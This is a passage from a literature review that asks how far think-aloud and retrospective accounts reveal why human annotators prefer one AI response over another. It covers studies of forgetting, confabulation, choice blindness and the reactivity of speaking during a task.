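Guan and colleagues tested replay-cued accounts in 2006 by tracking people's eyes while they worked at a computer and comparing the recording with what they said afterwards. In Hertzum's summary, 88% of the screen elements people mentioned matched elements they had looked at. Another 9% were misstatements, elements that fell between those in the recorded sequence. The remaining 3% were fabrications, elements that did not appear in the recorded sequence.

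A 3% fabrication rate is reassuringly low for a method that depends on memory. However, the percentages leave out anything people looked at but didn't mention. Someone who looked at twenty things, mentioned two and got both right would score 100%. The participants also had a replay in front of them, so they could have got some elements right just by describing it.

People remember much less about their own gaze when they have to reproduce it unaided. In *Even if I showed you where you looked*, 17 people searched crowded "Where's Waldo" pictures for three seconds at a time. On a third of the trials, they then had to click twelve places where they thought they had just looked. Half the time, a moving spotlight had shown them where they were looking during the search, but they still found it hard to remember. Ericsson and Simon's model would predict this, because people attend to what they find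 when they look, and seldom to where their eyes are pointing. Guan's participants mostly had to talk about what they had found.

If a person's account matches their gaze data, that shows they looked at something, but not that it mattered to them. In the ibuprofen example, an eye tracker could confirm that the annotator went back to the last line of Response A. It could not show whether the missing kidney warning led the annotator to choose B or whether they had already chosen B and were just checking.

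### Checking accounts against thinking aloud

A less encouraging result comes from Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, who studied mental work that leaves much less of a trail on a screen. Twenty-four students did four kinds of problem:

- adding three three-digit numbers in their heads
- unscrambling five-letter anagrams, such as GORRI for "rigor"
- choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff, for example a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30
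- completing Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which one figure is missing from a three-by-three grid

Each student did some problems in silence with no account, some while thinking aloud, and some in silence followed immediately by a retrospective account. As a cue for the retrospective account, students saw either their own answer alone, the original problem, or the problem with a replay of their eye movements on top. The researchers counted the statements in 448 accounts.

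| Task | Thinking aloud | Afterwards, seeing the answer | Afterwards, seeing the problem | Afterwards, seeing the problem and eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Anagrams | 13.2 | about 5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Gambles | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Raven's matrices | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 15.0 |

The column for people who saw only their answer gives the best indication of forgetting, because an answer offers little from which to reconstruct the work. These accounts were shorter than the think-aloud accounts in every task, by 25% for addition and by 74% for Raven's matrices. Russo and colleagues correctly predicted that, for addition and gambles, people would forget the early steps more than the later conclusions, since the early steps are easier to confuse with one another. For addition, people left out 82% of the early inferences and 30% of the late ones.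 For gambles, they left out 52% of the early inferences and none of the late ones. The pattern did not hold for anagrams, where people lost over 80% of the early inferences and a similar share of the late ones, or for Raven's matrices, where they lost more of the late ones.

Evidence of fabrication is more indirect. Someone who can see a sum while recalling how they solved it can do it again and describe the second attempt. Students who saw the addition problem during recall made 13.3 statements on average, 32% more than students who thought aloud while solving it. Russo and colleagues describe this as a 32% decrease, but the averages in their table show an increase. They conclude that showing people the original problem is a bad idea, particularly when the task follows a fixed procedure.

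Some of the extra statements may be true, though. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy on the addition task by 14 percentage points, presumably because talking competes with holding partial sums in mind. Ericsson and Simon note that people under heavy mental load tend to fall silent or report less, so the students may have taken steps they didn't say aloud and remembered some of them afterwards. Thinking aloud also raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 points, so for two of the four tasks the retrospective and running accounts describe somewhat different ways of working. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no perfect record to compare either account with. Their experiment gives the rates of missing and extra statements, but not the proportion of statements that were untrue.

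The retrospective method also changed accuracy in some tasks, even though the students worked in silence and spoke only afterwards. They knew they would be asked for an account, and Russo and colleagues suggest that some may have tried harder, or memorised a few steps to have something to say.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments by Guan's and Russo's teams measured different things, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. Guan and colleagues measured how much of what people said matched the record, whereas Russo and colleagues measured how much people said compared with thinking aloud. A person can forget most of a task and still be right about nearly everything they mention, which is roughly what we would expect from Duncker's remark.

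The cues also differed. A screen replay takes people through their session in order, while Russo's students in the answer-only condition had only one number or word as a cue. When students saw their eye movements, their accounts were about as long as the think-aloud ones. This doesn't show that they remembered more, because in that condition Russo and colleagues asked them to explain why they had looked where they did. The researchers call this request a mistake because it invites people to theorise, and they advise readers to be sceptical of those accounts.

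The type of task probably matters as well. Hertzum cites a usability study by McDonald and colleagues that, like Russo's, used thinking aloud as its standard, and found inaccuracies such as forgetting in only 2.4% of what people said afterwards. A replay shows website users the pages and buttons they attended to, but no recording contains the partial sums that people attend to when adding numbers in their heads. A recording of a preference comparison shows the two responses, but not the annotator's doubts about a claim or their sense that one answer is a bit smug.

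### How quickly memories fade

People can lose information from short-term memory within seconds. In a standard laboratory procedure that Ericsson and Simon describe, people try to remember some information while repeatedly subtracting 7 from a number, and the subtraction soon makes the information inaccessible. Making the next comparison could have the same effect on an annotator's memory of the previous one. A researcher who wants an immediate account should therefore ask for it before the next item opens, because an annotator who labels even one more item will have to rely on long-term memory.

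Longer delays are harder to assess because Ohnemus and Biers did not test accuracy in their usability experiment with the 24-hour delay. After a day, people might remember less and reconstruct more, yet talk for just as long and still give designers good ideas.

Studies of eyewitness memory measure accuracy. In an experiment described by Binghamton University, students watched a video of a purse-snatching and answered multiple-choice questions about it. One group answered immediately and again after 48 hours, and the other answered only after 48 hours. Immediate answers were more accurate than first answers given after 48 hours, and the group that answered immediately also forgot less in between. If this carried over to labelling, annotators who gave a brief account straight after labelling an item would be more likely to discuss it properly two days later. But the students were recalling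 events they had watched, whereas annotators would be recalling their thoughts, which may fade faster or be harder to check once they fade.

Some older experiments on learning concern thoughts more directly. Researchers rewarded certain responses without explaining the rule, then asked participants whether they had noticed it. In early studies, participants often seemed to have learned the rule without being aware of it. Ericsson and Simon point out that the interviews were short, that some took place only after a further series of unrewarded trials, and that the questions were as general as "What did you think the experiment was about?" When later researchers asked people immediately after the last learning trials what they had been thinking, most found no learning without awareness. But these studies also asked more specific questions, which critics said gave the rule away, so the improvement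 can't all be attributed to asking sooner.

Delays are hard to compare across published studies of stimulated recall because researchers leave out other details that affect memory. *Stimulated recall protocols*, a review of 171 studies of second-language learners published between 2000 and 2024, found that researchers seldom reported the instructions they gave participants. Being told to explain rather than recall may change participants' answers more than an extra day's delay would.

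### Whether a replay helps

A replay seems to help people say more. Olsen and colleagues compared accounts of website use given with no cue, with a video, with eye movements drawn on a still image, and with eye movements drawn on a video. According to Hertzum, the video and gaze cues led to more talk and the discovery of more usability problems than no cue did. Adding eye movements to a video further increased the amount of talk but barely increased the number of problems found, though the extra talk may have been useful in other ways.

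Two later experiments gave different results on whether showing people their eye movements helps. Elbabour and colleagues, in *Eye Tracking in Retrospective Think-Aloud Usability Testing*, had 24 people use two charity websites, then describe their thoughts while watching a plain video for one site and a video with their eye movements for the other. On the first site, 45% of the 78 problems came up only with eye movements, 27% only with the plain video, and 28% with both. The split was almost the same on the second site. Eye movements helped mainly with minor problems, many of them about navigation and comprehension. Of the 55 serious problems, 21 came up only with eye movements and 16 only with the plain video. Elling and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference between the two kinds of replay in the number of problems, their type or how the researchers detected them.

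Part of the disagreement may come from whether seeing the eye movements helps the evaluator or the participant. In the study by Elbabour and colleagues, the evaluators counted problems they saw in the recordings as well as problems participants described. An evaluator who sees someone's gaze pass over a button three times can record a problem even if the participant says nothing. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better observation by the evaluator, so the total doesn't show how much better the participants remembered.

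Participants said that seeing their eye movements in a replay reminded them of details the mouse didn't show, such as what they had been looking at on a page. Some also found the moving marker distracting and fell silent for longer. The reminder could be more useful for a preference comparison, where the annotator mostly reads, than for a website task that involves a lot of clicking. The distraction could also be worse, because the marker would move across the text the annotator is trying to think about. None of these experiments tested whether the thoughts participants reported during a replay had occurred during the task.

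### Similar items and practised annotators

Preference comparisons are short, which in one respect makes them well suited to retrospective accounts. Ericsson and Simon recommend brief tasks followed immediately by the report, so that people rely as little as possible on long-term memory. An annotator who makes a comparison in less than a minute and then describes it immediately comes close to meeting this recommendation.

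Labelling sessions usually involve more than one comparison, though, and similar items blur together in memory. On Ericsson and Simon's model, people sometimes retrieve the wrong one. An annotator who has just judged forty pairs of medical answers may sincerely remember checking one pair for a drug interaction when they actually checked the pair before it. A replay should reduce such mix-ups by showing which pair is in question. It could also hide them, because a memory from another pair will often fit the one on the screen, leaving the researcher little reason to doubt the annotator's account.

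Ericsson and Simon mention one situation in which repetition does less harm. In an experiment by Frankel and colleagues, people worked through four problems, each with a run of 30 trials without feedback, and afterwards described how they had chosen their responses. Their descriptions fitted more than 90% of the runs. They were recalling a rule they had applied repeatedly, which is much easier than recalling a single trial. Likewise, an annotator may correctly report that they generally mark down answers without sources, but be unable to say whether they did so on item 27.

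Experience is likely to reduce what annotators can report. A newcomer who checks each response against the guidelines attends to every criterion in turn. After several thousand items, the same person may recognise a weak answer almost immediately. The shortest steps in Ericsson and Simon's model last a second or two, so a judgement made in two seconds might leave only its result in memory. They also cite experiments in which practised participants stopped attending to the meaning of what they read and relied on regular features of the display. If experienced annotators rely on headings and bullet points in a similar way, they may be the least able to report it.

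The closest thing to labelling in Ericsson and Simon's review is a study of clinical psychologists who judged a series of profiles twice. The second time, some of them had to talk through their judgements and answer questions about them. This group took two or three times as long as those who worked in silence, and they seem to have weighed the information differently than they had the first time. Ericsson and Simon interpret this to mean that skilled judges mostly rely on recognition, and that explaining makes them reason instead. Asking afterwards would avoid this, but an expert who recognised a good answer without reasoning would have no reasoning to recall.

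Written guidelines can make it harder to tell whether annotators are remembering a judgement or reconstructing it. Russo and colleagues thought reconstruction was easiest when a task follows a known procedure, and guidelines often supply one, such as checking accuracy first, then safety, then style. When annotators see the two responses again, they can go through these steps and describe them fluently whether or not they followed them the first time. Annotators told only to pick the better answer have less to reconstruct from, so their accounts may be shorter but more trustworthy.

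Research in psychology or usability testing has given some attention to forgetting, confusion between items, practice, delay and the value of a replay. None of the labelling research described so far has measured these effects in annotators' accounts, so all the effects on labelling given here are inferred from other tasks. *PERSONAJUDGE* comes nearest. Its annotators made 100 judgements per dataset, and the researchers tested whether the annotators' comments on the replays helped a language model predict each person's other labels. This measures how useful the comments were, but not whether they were memories of the judgements. An annotator who forgot the item entirely but explained the choice by their usual standards could help the model as much as one who remembered it.

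It would be fairly easy to test whether annotators confuse one item with another. Annotators could label either five or forty similar pairs while an interaction log recorded which response they returned to and when. They would then describe, without a replay, what they did on one of the pairs. If those who labelled forty pairs more often described events logged under a different pair, the difference would give a first estimate of how often annotators remember the wrong item.

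## When people give reasons that were not theirs

Confabulation is when an annotator sincerely gives a reason that had no influence on their choice. It differs from forgetting a thought, which usually means the annotator leaves it out of their account. Suppose the ibuprofen annotator picked Response B because it was easier to read, but says afterwards that they picked it because of the kidney warning. They did read the warning and think about it, so they remember their thoughts correctly and are wrong only about why they chose B.

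### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against trusting the reasons people give. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Something can influence a person's judgement without the person being able to report the influence, even if they were fully aware of the thing itself.
2. People seldom answer "I don't know" when someone asks why they judged as they did. They offer a reason, and often deny the real influence if the questioner suggests it.
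3. Outsiders who have only read a description of the situation name much the same influences, whether right or wrong.
4. So people probably find their reasons as an outsider would, by judging what could plausibly have caused such a response, and don't consult a memory of how they reached it.
5. An accurate reason is therefore no proof of introspection, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one.

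Nisbett and Wilson's most famous evidence comes from a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to sway people with the smell of the garments. They guess that shoppers hold off choosing early items in case something better comes later.

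Position could influence a preference comparison similarly, though not necessarily in the same direction. An annotator who tends to favour the first response might read A, form a good impression, and hold B to a higher standard. If a researcher asks why they chose A, they will say it was more thorough, because coming first doesn't make an answer good. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss the influence of order, position and contrast with the previous item, since these seem absurd reasons for liking something.

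The parallel is imperfect because the stockings were identical and two AI responses are not. A shopper who said that one pair was better made had to be wrong, but response A may well have been more thorough than B, with position only tipping a close decision. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that the factors they varied may have contributed to people's choices without being the main cause, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more. They also allow that people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish.

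Another of their experiments is in some ways closer to labelling. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which reversed cause and effect. An annotator who enjoys a response's tone might similarly judge its facts more generously, and then say they preferred it for its accuracy.

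The claim about outsiders rests partly on an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. Outsiders who had not seen the application guessed how such facts would influence them. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.77 to 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' answers closely matched the real effects (0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' answers matched the real effects poorly (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11).

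These are correlations between group averages, so individual readers could still have known what had swayed them. A later reanalysis criticised the original statistics and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in general.

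### Choice blindness

The stockings study showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which individual shoppers it had swayed. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to identify individuals who gave a false reason.

Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every sign of detection in later interviews raised the total to no more than 26%. People missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between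 similar ones. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

Some people give reasons that fit only the wrong photograph, such as saying they liked a woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others give reasons that fit only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues count the remark about the smile as a truthful report. It shows that the person remembered something about the face they chose, but it doesn't prove that they chose it for the smile.

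Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices. A researcher therefore can't tell whether an account is true from how detailed or confident it sounds. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, that people normally confabulate and that truthful reporting is what needs to be argued for. The result doesn't require a conclusion that strong, because people's true and false explanations can sound the same.

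Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006, *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*) present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Choice blindness also occurs with things other than faces. When Hall et al. (2010, *Magic at the Marketplace*) secretly switched samples of jam and tea, shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

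Some participants may notice the swap and be too polite to mention it, but politeness can't be the whole explanation. Vogel, in a thesis on choice blindness, found that people accept some false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it. Johansson also told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, by Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect some of the swaps they appear to miss.

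### Swapping AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on preference comparisons. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. On four of these pages, the response was the one the participant had rejected. The pages did not label the response A or B, or show the other response.

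Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 182 (91%) pass. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Language models then sorted the 200 justifications by which response each seemed to describe, without information on which swaps Wu had counted as detected. The results were checked by hand and by a second round of models.

| Content of the justification | Number | Share | Example |
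|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the displayed response is not the one they chose | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Matches the swapped response on the page | 42 | 21% | Praises "a clear list of steps" that only the swapped response contains |
| Matches the response they originally chose | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original response contains |
| Matches neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

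One participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised its accuracy, citing its statement that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. This reason can't have led to the choice, because it supports the answer the participant had rejected.

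Forty-two justifications, or 21% of the total, were clearly confabulated because they matched the swapped text. The 91% figure is the share of swaps that went undetected, not the share of justifications that were false. The coders could trace the content to one response in 111 of the undetected cases, and 62% of those matched the original. Those participants may have remembered what they liked and written it down without rereading the page, in which case their reasons were still connected with their real choice. The 71 vague justifications are uninformative, since a person could write "Good response" about almost anything.

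The materials may have made swaps easy to miss. Wu only required the two responses to differ by a little over a tenth of their text, so some pairs may have been nearly the same. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time, not far above chance, which suggests many of the choices were close or careless. A professional annotator who has spent several minutes comparing two long medical answers might notice more swaps.

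An annotator who misses a swap may still have had a good reason for the original label. They can choose A for that reason, forget it, and accept B as their choice a moment later. The results are stronger evidence about justifications than about labels, although Wu takes them as a warning about the preference data used to train AI models. They are a particular problem for projects that collect written rationales alongside the chosen response, because an annotator can write a specific and sensible rationale just by describing the text on the page.

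### What a replay would change

Wu's participants saw a single response and were falsely told they had chosen it. A faithful replay of the session would have shown both responses and the click on the one they preferred, and few people would then have defended the other. So a replay prevents the error that choice blindness experiments are designed to cause.

Replay can't stop an annotator from inventing a reason for their choice. In the ibuprofen replay, the kidney warning is on the screen as a ready explanation, and the scroll back to the end of A makes that explanation more convincing. If the annotator actually picked B because it was easier to read, the replay would help them give a false explanation that matches the log.

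The protection also depends on the replay being correct. Labelling software often shuffles which response appears on the left, and a mistake in undoing the shuffle could mark the wrong response as chosen. Wu's results suggest that many annotators would explain the wrong choice without pointing out the mistake. It would be sensible to test the replay software on choices the researcher already knows.

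### Remembering a thought and working out a cause

Ericsson and Simon's 1980 reply to Nisbett and Wilson is the main defence of retrospective think-aloud. They argue that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review seldom asked people to remember their thoughts. In one experiment, the researchers told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had. People naturally respond to such a question by thinking of a theory. One participant suggested that building radios as a boy had got him used to shocks.

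Many of the questions were also about things that had never been in anyone's memory. A participant can't remember why they behaved differently from people in another group, because they never compared themselves with that group. Other participants had to say how they would have reacted in a different situation. The position effect on stockings is similar, since it becomes visible only when someone adds up many shoppers' choices. Ericsson and Simon add that in most of the studies, too much time had passed for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory.

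The objection about delay is weaker than the others. Nisbett and Wilson say they often asked within seconds, and the shoppers gave their reasons as soon as they had chosen. If a shopper never attended to position as a cause, asking sooner would not have helped.

The two sides agree more about what people can report than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, what they intend and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that this is almost exactly what their own model predicts people can report. By either account, an annotator could report "I noticed that B mentioned kidneys" from memory, but may have had to infer the causal claim in "I chose B because it mentioned kidneys".

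The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings study confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might correctly describe looking at each pair in turn and choosing the last, without knowing that its position had influenced them. On this view, the study gives no reason to distrust the shopper's description.

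Retrospective think-aloud can show what annotators noticed and considered, but it reveals much less about why they chose as they did. An annotator who remembers thinking "that's dangerous, so not A" might still have chosen B because of its layout, and they can't tell from memory what they would have chosen with a different layout.

### Whether a better interview helps

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment to test whether people could do better with help. Thirty students chose one face from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three of each student's chosen photographs. After two of the swaps, the experimenter showed the student the photograph and asked, as usual, why they had chosen it. After the other, the student left the photograph face down and had a guided interview lasting 17 to 45 minutes.

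The interviewer avoided the word "why", which the researchers think invites people to justify themselves. Students first had to mentally return to the moment of choosing, hear the question again and picture both faces. The interviewer then asked what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. If a student began to theorise or talk in general terms, the interviewer brought them back to that moment. The students turned the photograph over only at the end.

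| | After the guided interview | After the usual question |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap immediately | 8 of 25 (32%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Noticed or identified it by the end of the session | 20 of 25 (80%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Elsewhere in the paper, the totals are 24 and 46, but the difference is large either way. It is also surprising, because the guided students had gone far longer without seeing the photograph. The 80% figure overstates spontaneous detection because it includes students who identified the swapped face only after the experimenter had explained the trick. The immediate figures are a better measure.

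Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the interview helped students remember which face they had chosen. A person could remember the face and still be wrong about what attracted them to it. The two conditions also differed in what the students were looking at. Those who got the usual question were told to look carefully at the wrong face in front of them, while the guided students described their choice only from memory.

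The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped and could have given unintended hints. The researchers say the questions never suggested content, but some questions in a published transcript offered alternatives. For example, the interviewer asked a student whether he had looked at the hair and forehead together or one after the other. After five seconds, the student answered "at the same time". He may have remembered this, or felt that he had to pick one.

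The few guided students who never detected the swap had all chosen by the feeling a face gave them, while most of those who detected it had at least partly compared features. The numbers are too small to support much, but they are consistent with the suspicion that annotators who choose on overall impression will have the least to recall.

A half-hour interview about each item is impractical for most labelling projects. A researcher who takes a short account before the replay can get some of the benefit in less time by showing only the user's prompt at that stage, so that the annotator can't construct a reason from the responses.

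### Guidelines, employers and hindsight

Paid annotators have further reasons to give a particular kind of answer. The most relevant evidence on these reasons comes mostly from other tasks, so it can show how they might affect answers but not how strong they are in labelling.

Written guidelines give annotators ready-made reasons. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists made diagnoses, or stockbrokers rated shares, and then said how much weight they had given each piece of information. Their stated weights differed substantially from the weights that best explained their judgements, but in almost every study the two corresponded to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson credit this overlap to training. The professionals had learned which factors ought to count, and could probably have listed them before seeing any cases. Annotators who give "accuracy" as a reason because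 their guidelines put it first would often be right, since people do follow their training, but the researcher would learn little beyond what the guidelines already said.

Annotators may also feel they have to defend the label, particularly if the interviewer works for the company that pays them. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that people asked "why" tend to treat the question as ordinary conversation, where they are expected to give a justification that makes sense to the other person. "I was tired and B was shorter" is a poor answer to give an employer, even if it is true. An annotator who gives a better reason instead is concealing the real one if they know it, and confabulating if they have come to believe the better one. A researcher who hears only the account can't tell which is happening.

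Wu's participants are the closest case because they were paid. The justification page rejected answers that were too short, so a participant with no particular reason still had to write one. Nine people who never objected to a swap described the manipulation in the final questionnaire. They may have noticed at the time and said nothing to avoid making trouble, or worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them. Wu did not vary the pay or who would read the justifications, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

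People who change their minds can misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on school busing, which meant transporting children between districts to integrate schools racially. High-school students gave their opinions on a form, and a week or two later joined a discussion in which a student working for the researchers argued persistently against the group's view. Most of those who had favoured busing changed sides. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned them that their answers would be checked against the form. The converted students remembered having opposed busing all along, and none reported that the discussion had changed their position. Students who had not joined a discussion recalled their opinions accurately.

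In many labelling projects, annotators who disagree about an item discuss it and settle on a final label. An annotator who gives a retrospective account after such a discussion can't easily misremember their original label, because the replay shows it. But the replay doesn't show how sure they were or which objections they took seriously, so they may remember doubting the original label from the start when a colleague gave them those doubts during the discussion.

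## Speaking during the task compared with speaking afterwards

An annotator who speaks while comparing two responses has little to remember and has not yet heard what colleagues think, so a concurrent think-aloud avoids many of the errors in retrospective accounts. The drawback is reactivity, meaning that talking may change the judgement the researcher wants to study. Psychologists and usability testers have mostly measured reactivity on puzzles and websites, where they can check whether people got the answer right. A preference comparison usually has no right answer, so talking could change an annotator's choice without anyone knowing whether the choice got better or worse.

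### Saying a thought and explaining it

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it in silence. Instructions to simply say their thoughts aloud made people slower but had no detectable effect on how well they did. Instructions to describe or explain their thoughts did affect performance, usually by improving it. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this difference.

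Someone who has to justify each move in a puzzle may catch a mistake and solve it better. In a study of annotators, a similar improvement would be a problem, because the researcher wants to know how they label on an ordinary day. If explaining makes them more careful, the study no longer describes how annotators work when they produce the labels that train the model.

Plain thinking aloud can also interfere with a task. Hertzum cites experiments in which it worsened performance on spatial tasks, affected people's sense of time and changed how drivers braked and accelerated. People also depart from the plain form. In four usability experiments meant to use it, explanations and descriptions of problems made up 14% to 34% of what people said while working.

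Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger single test of plain thinking aloud, reported in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They asked 640 people to speak while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to speak. On the same problems, those who spoke found the solution 49% of the time and the others 53%. If talking made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.067), so talking may do slight harm or none. Talking slowed people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds per problem to 125.1.

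Wurgaft and colleagues also tested whether talking changed which problems were hard, as it might if people solved them in a different way. They correlated the success rates for each problem between two groups that both spoke, and between a group that spoke and one that did not. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.79, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that talking did not change how people solved the problems, but the evidence is indirect, because people could change their method and still fail on the same problems.

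The experiment also shows that a concurrent think-aloud can lose a lot of data when no researcher is present. Participants worked online, and software checked every 20 seconds whether they were talking enough and prompted them if not. The team still discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task. A project that recruits annotators online might lose a similar share.

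### Analysing a preference can change it

People's reasons for liking something are often harder to put into words than the steps of an arithmetic problem. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analysed their reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some had to analyse their reasons, and others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

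Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. A student might mark a jam down for being runny because that is easier to describe than what is good about its taste. Evaluating many attributes, they suggest, can instead make people's judgements more moderate, so that they distinguish less between the options.

Both effects could occur in preference comparisons. If a researcher asks "why?" while an annotator is still deciding, the annotator may find headings or a spelling mistake easier to mention than the clarity of an explanation, and so give them more weight in the choice. A form that asks for separate scores on accuracy, tone and completeness before the overall choice could make two responses seem closer than they did at first reading. Some projects use such forms for ordinary labelling, so this would affect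 their labels even when nobody is studying how annotators think. However, these predictions come from studies of jam and college courses, and AI responses have features, such as factual errors, that an annotator may only find by looking carefully.

Agreement with experts is also a debatable standard for a preference, since a student who likes a cheap, sweet jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that attitudes people form after thinking about their reasons may be better informed and less impulsive. They still expect some harm, because they assume that people left to themselves often form preferences that suit them. For research on human feedback, a change in preference is a problem even if it is an improvement, since the researcher would be collecting an explanation for a preference that the annotator formed only because someone asked for an explanation.

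### Essay raters who thought aloud

Marking essays is much closer to annotation than the arithmetic and jam tasks are. Barkaoui (2011), in *Think-aloud protocols in research on essay rating*, studied about 60 people who scored essays written in English as a second language. Roughly half were trainee teachers who had never marked such essays, and the rest were experienced teachers. Twenty-five of the raters each scored 12 essays in silence and then a different 12 while thinking aloud. At least two weeks later, they repeated the procedure with a different scale. One scale had a single overall score, and the other had separate scores for five aspects of the writing, such as organisation and accuracy.

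Raters who were strict in silence were mostly strict when they spoke, with a correlation of 0.83. However, Barkaoui found that raters were unusually harsh or lenient to a statistically significant degree in 10 of the 50 combinations of rater and condition. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% threshold. Raters were also slightly less consistent when they spoke. Their average rose from 0.92 to 1.06 on a measure that equals 1 when a rater's scores vary as much as the statistical model predicts.

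In interviews, 19 of the 25 participants said thinking aloud had not affected their scores. But 14 thought it had slowed them down, and seven said it had lowered their confidence. Six said hearing their own voice made them second-guess themselves, while others thought it helped them judge better. Barkaoui had told them to talk as if to themselves, but seven seem to have spoken with a listener in mind.

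It's unclear from the study how much of this was due to talking, because raters always worked in silence first and aloud second, and on different essays. Practice with an unfamiliar scale or the essays themselves could explain some of the shifts. The pattern is still a useful warning for labelling studies, because an average can stay much the same while individual annotators change. If thinking aloud pushed some annotators towards longer responses and others towards shorter ones, the overall preference for length might look unchanged.

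Concurrent accounts were not complete either. Nine raters, six of them experienced, said they could not voice all their thoughts. Barkaoui also suggests that reading an essay aloud helps raters notice small errors but makes it harder to follow the essay as a whole. An annotator who reads two AI responses aloud might notice a typo in A but overlook that B answers the question better.

### Working in silence with an interview to come

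Silence during the task doesn't rule out reactivity if people know they will have to narrate later. In Willis and McDonald's study, the timing of the narration affected how people used two museum websites, although the researchers had expected no difference because participants worked in silence either way. The table gives the averages for their 24 participants.

| Measure | Narrating after every task | Narrating once at the end | Significant difference |
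|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 144 seconds | 121 seconds | Yes |
| Mouse clicks | 12.3 | 8.9 | Yes |
| Wrong turns not corrected within 15 seconds | 5.1 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Slips corrected within 15 seconds | 3.2 | 2.6 | No |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 3.9 | 3.6 | No |

The number of wrong turns probably overstates the difference. Willis and McDonald counted each further click along a wrong route as another wrong turn, so one long detour could count as several. Participants completed about as many tasks whether they spoke during the task or afterwards.

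Interviews afterwards suggest several reasons for the slower work. Six participants said they explored more when they had to narrate after every task, and one of them looked for things to do to avoid sitting in silence during the replay. Three tried to remember what they were doing. Four found the narration disruptive. One, however, tried to work faster to have less to talk about. Ten said they had just concentrated on the tasks, so the effect may have come mainly from a minority.

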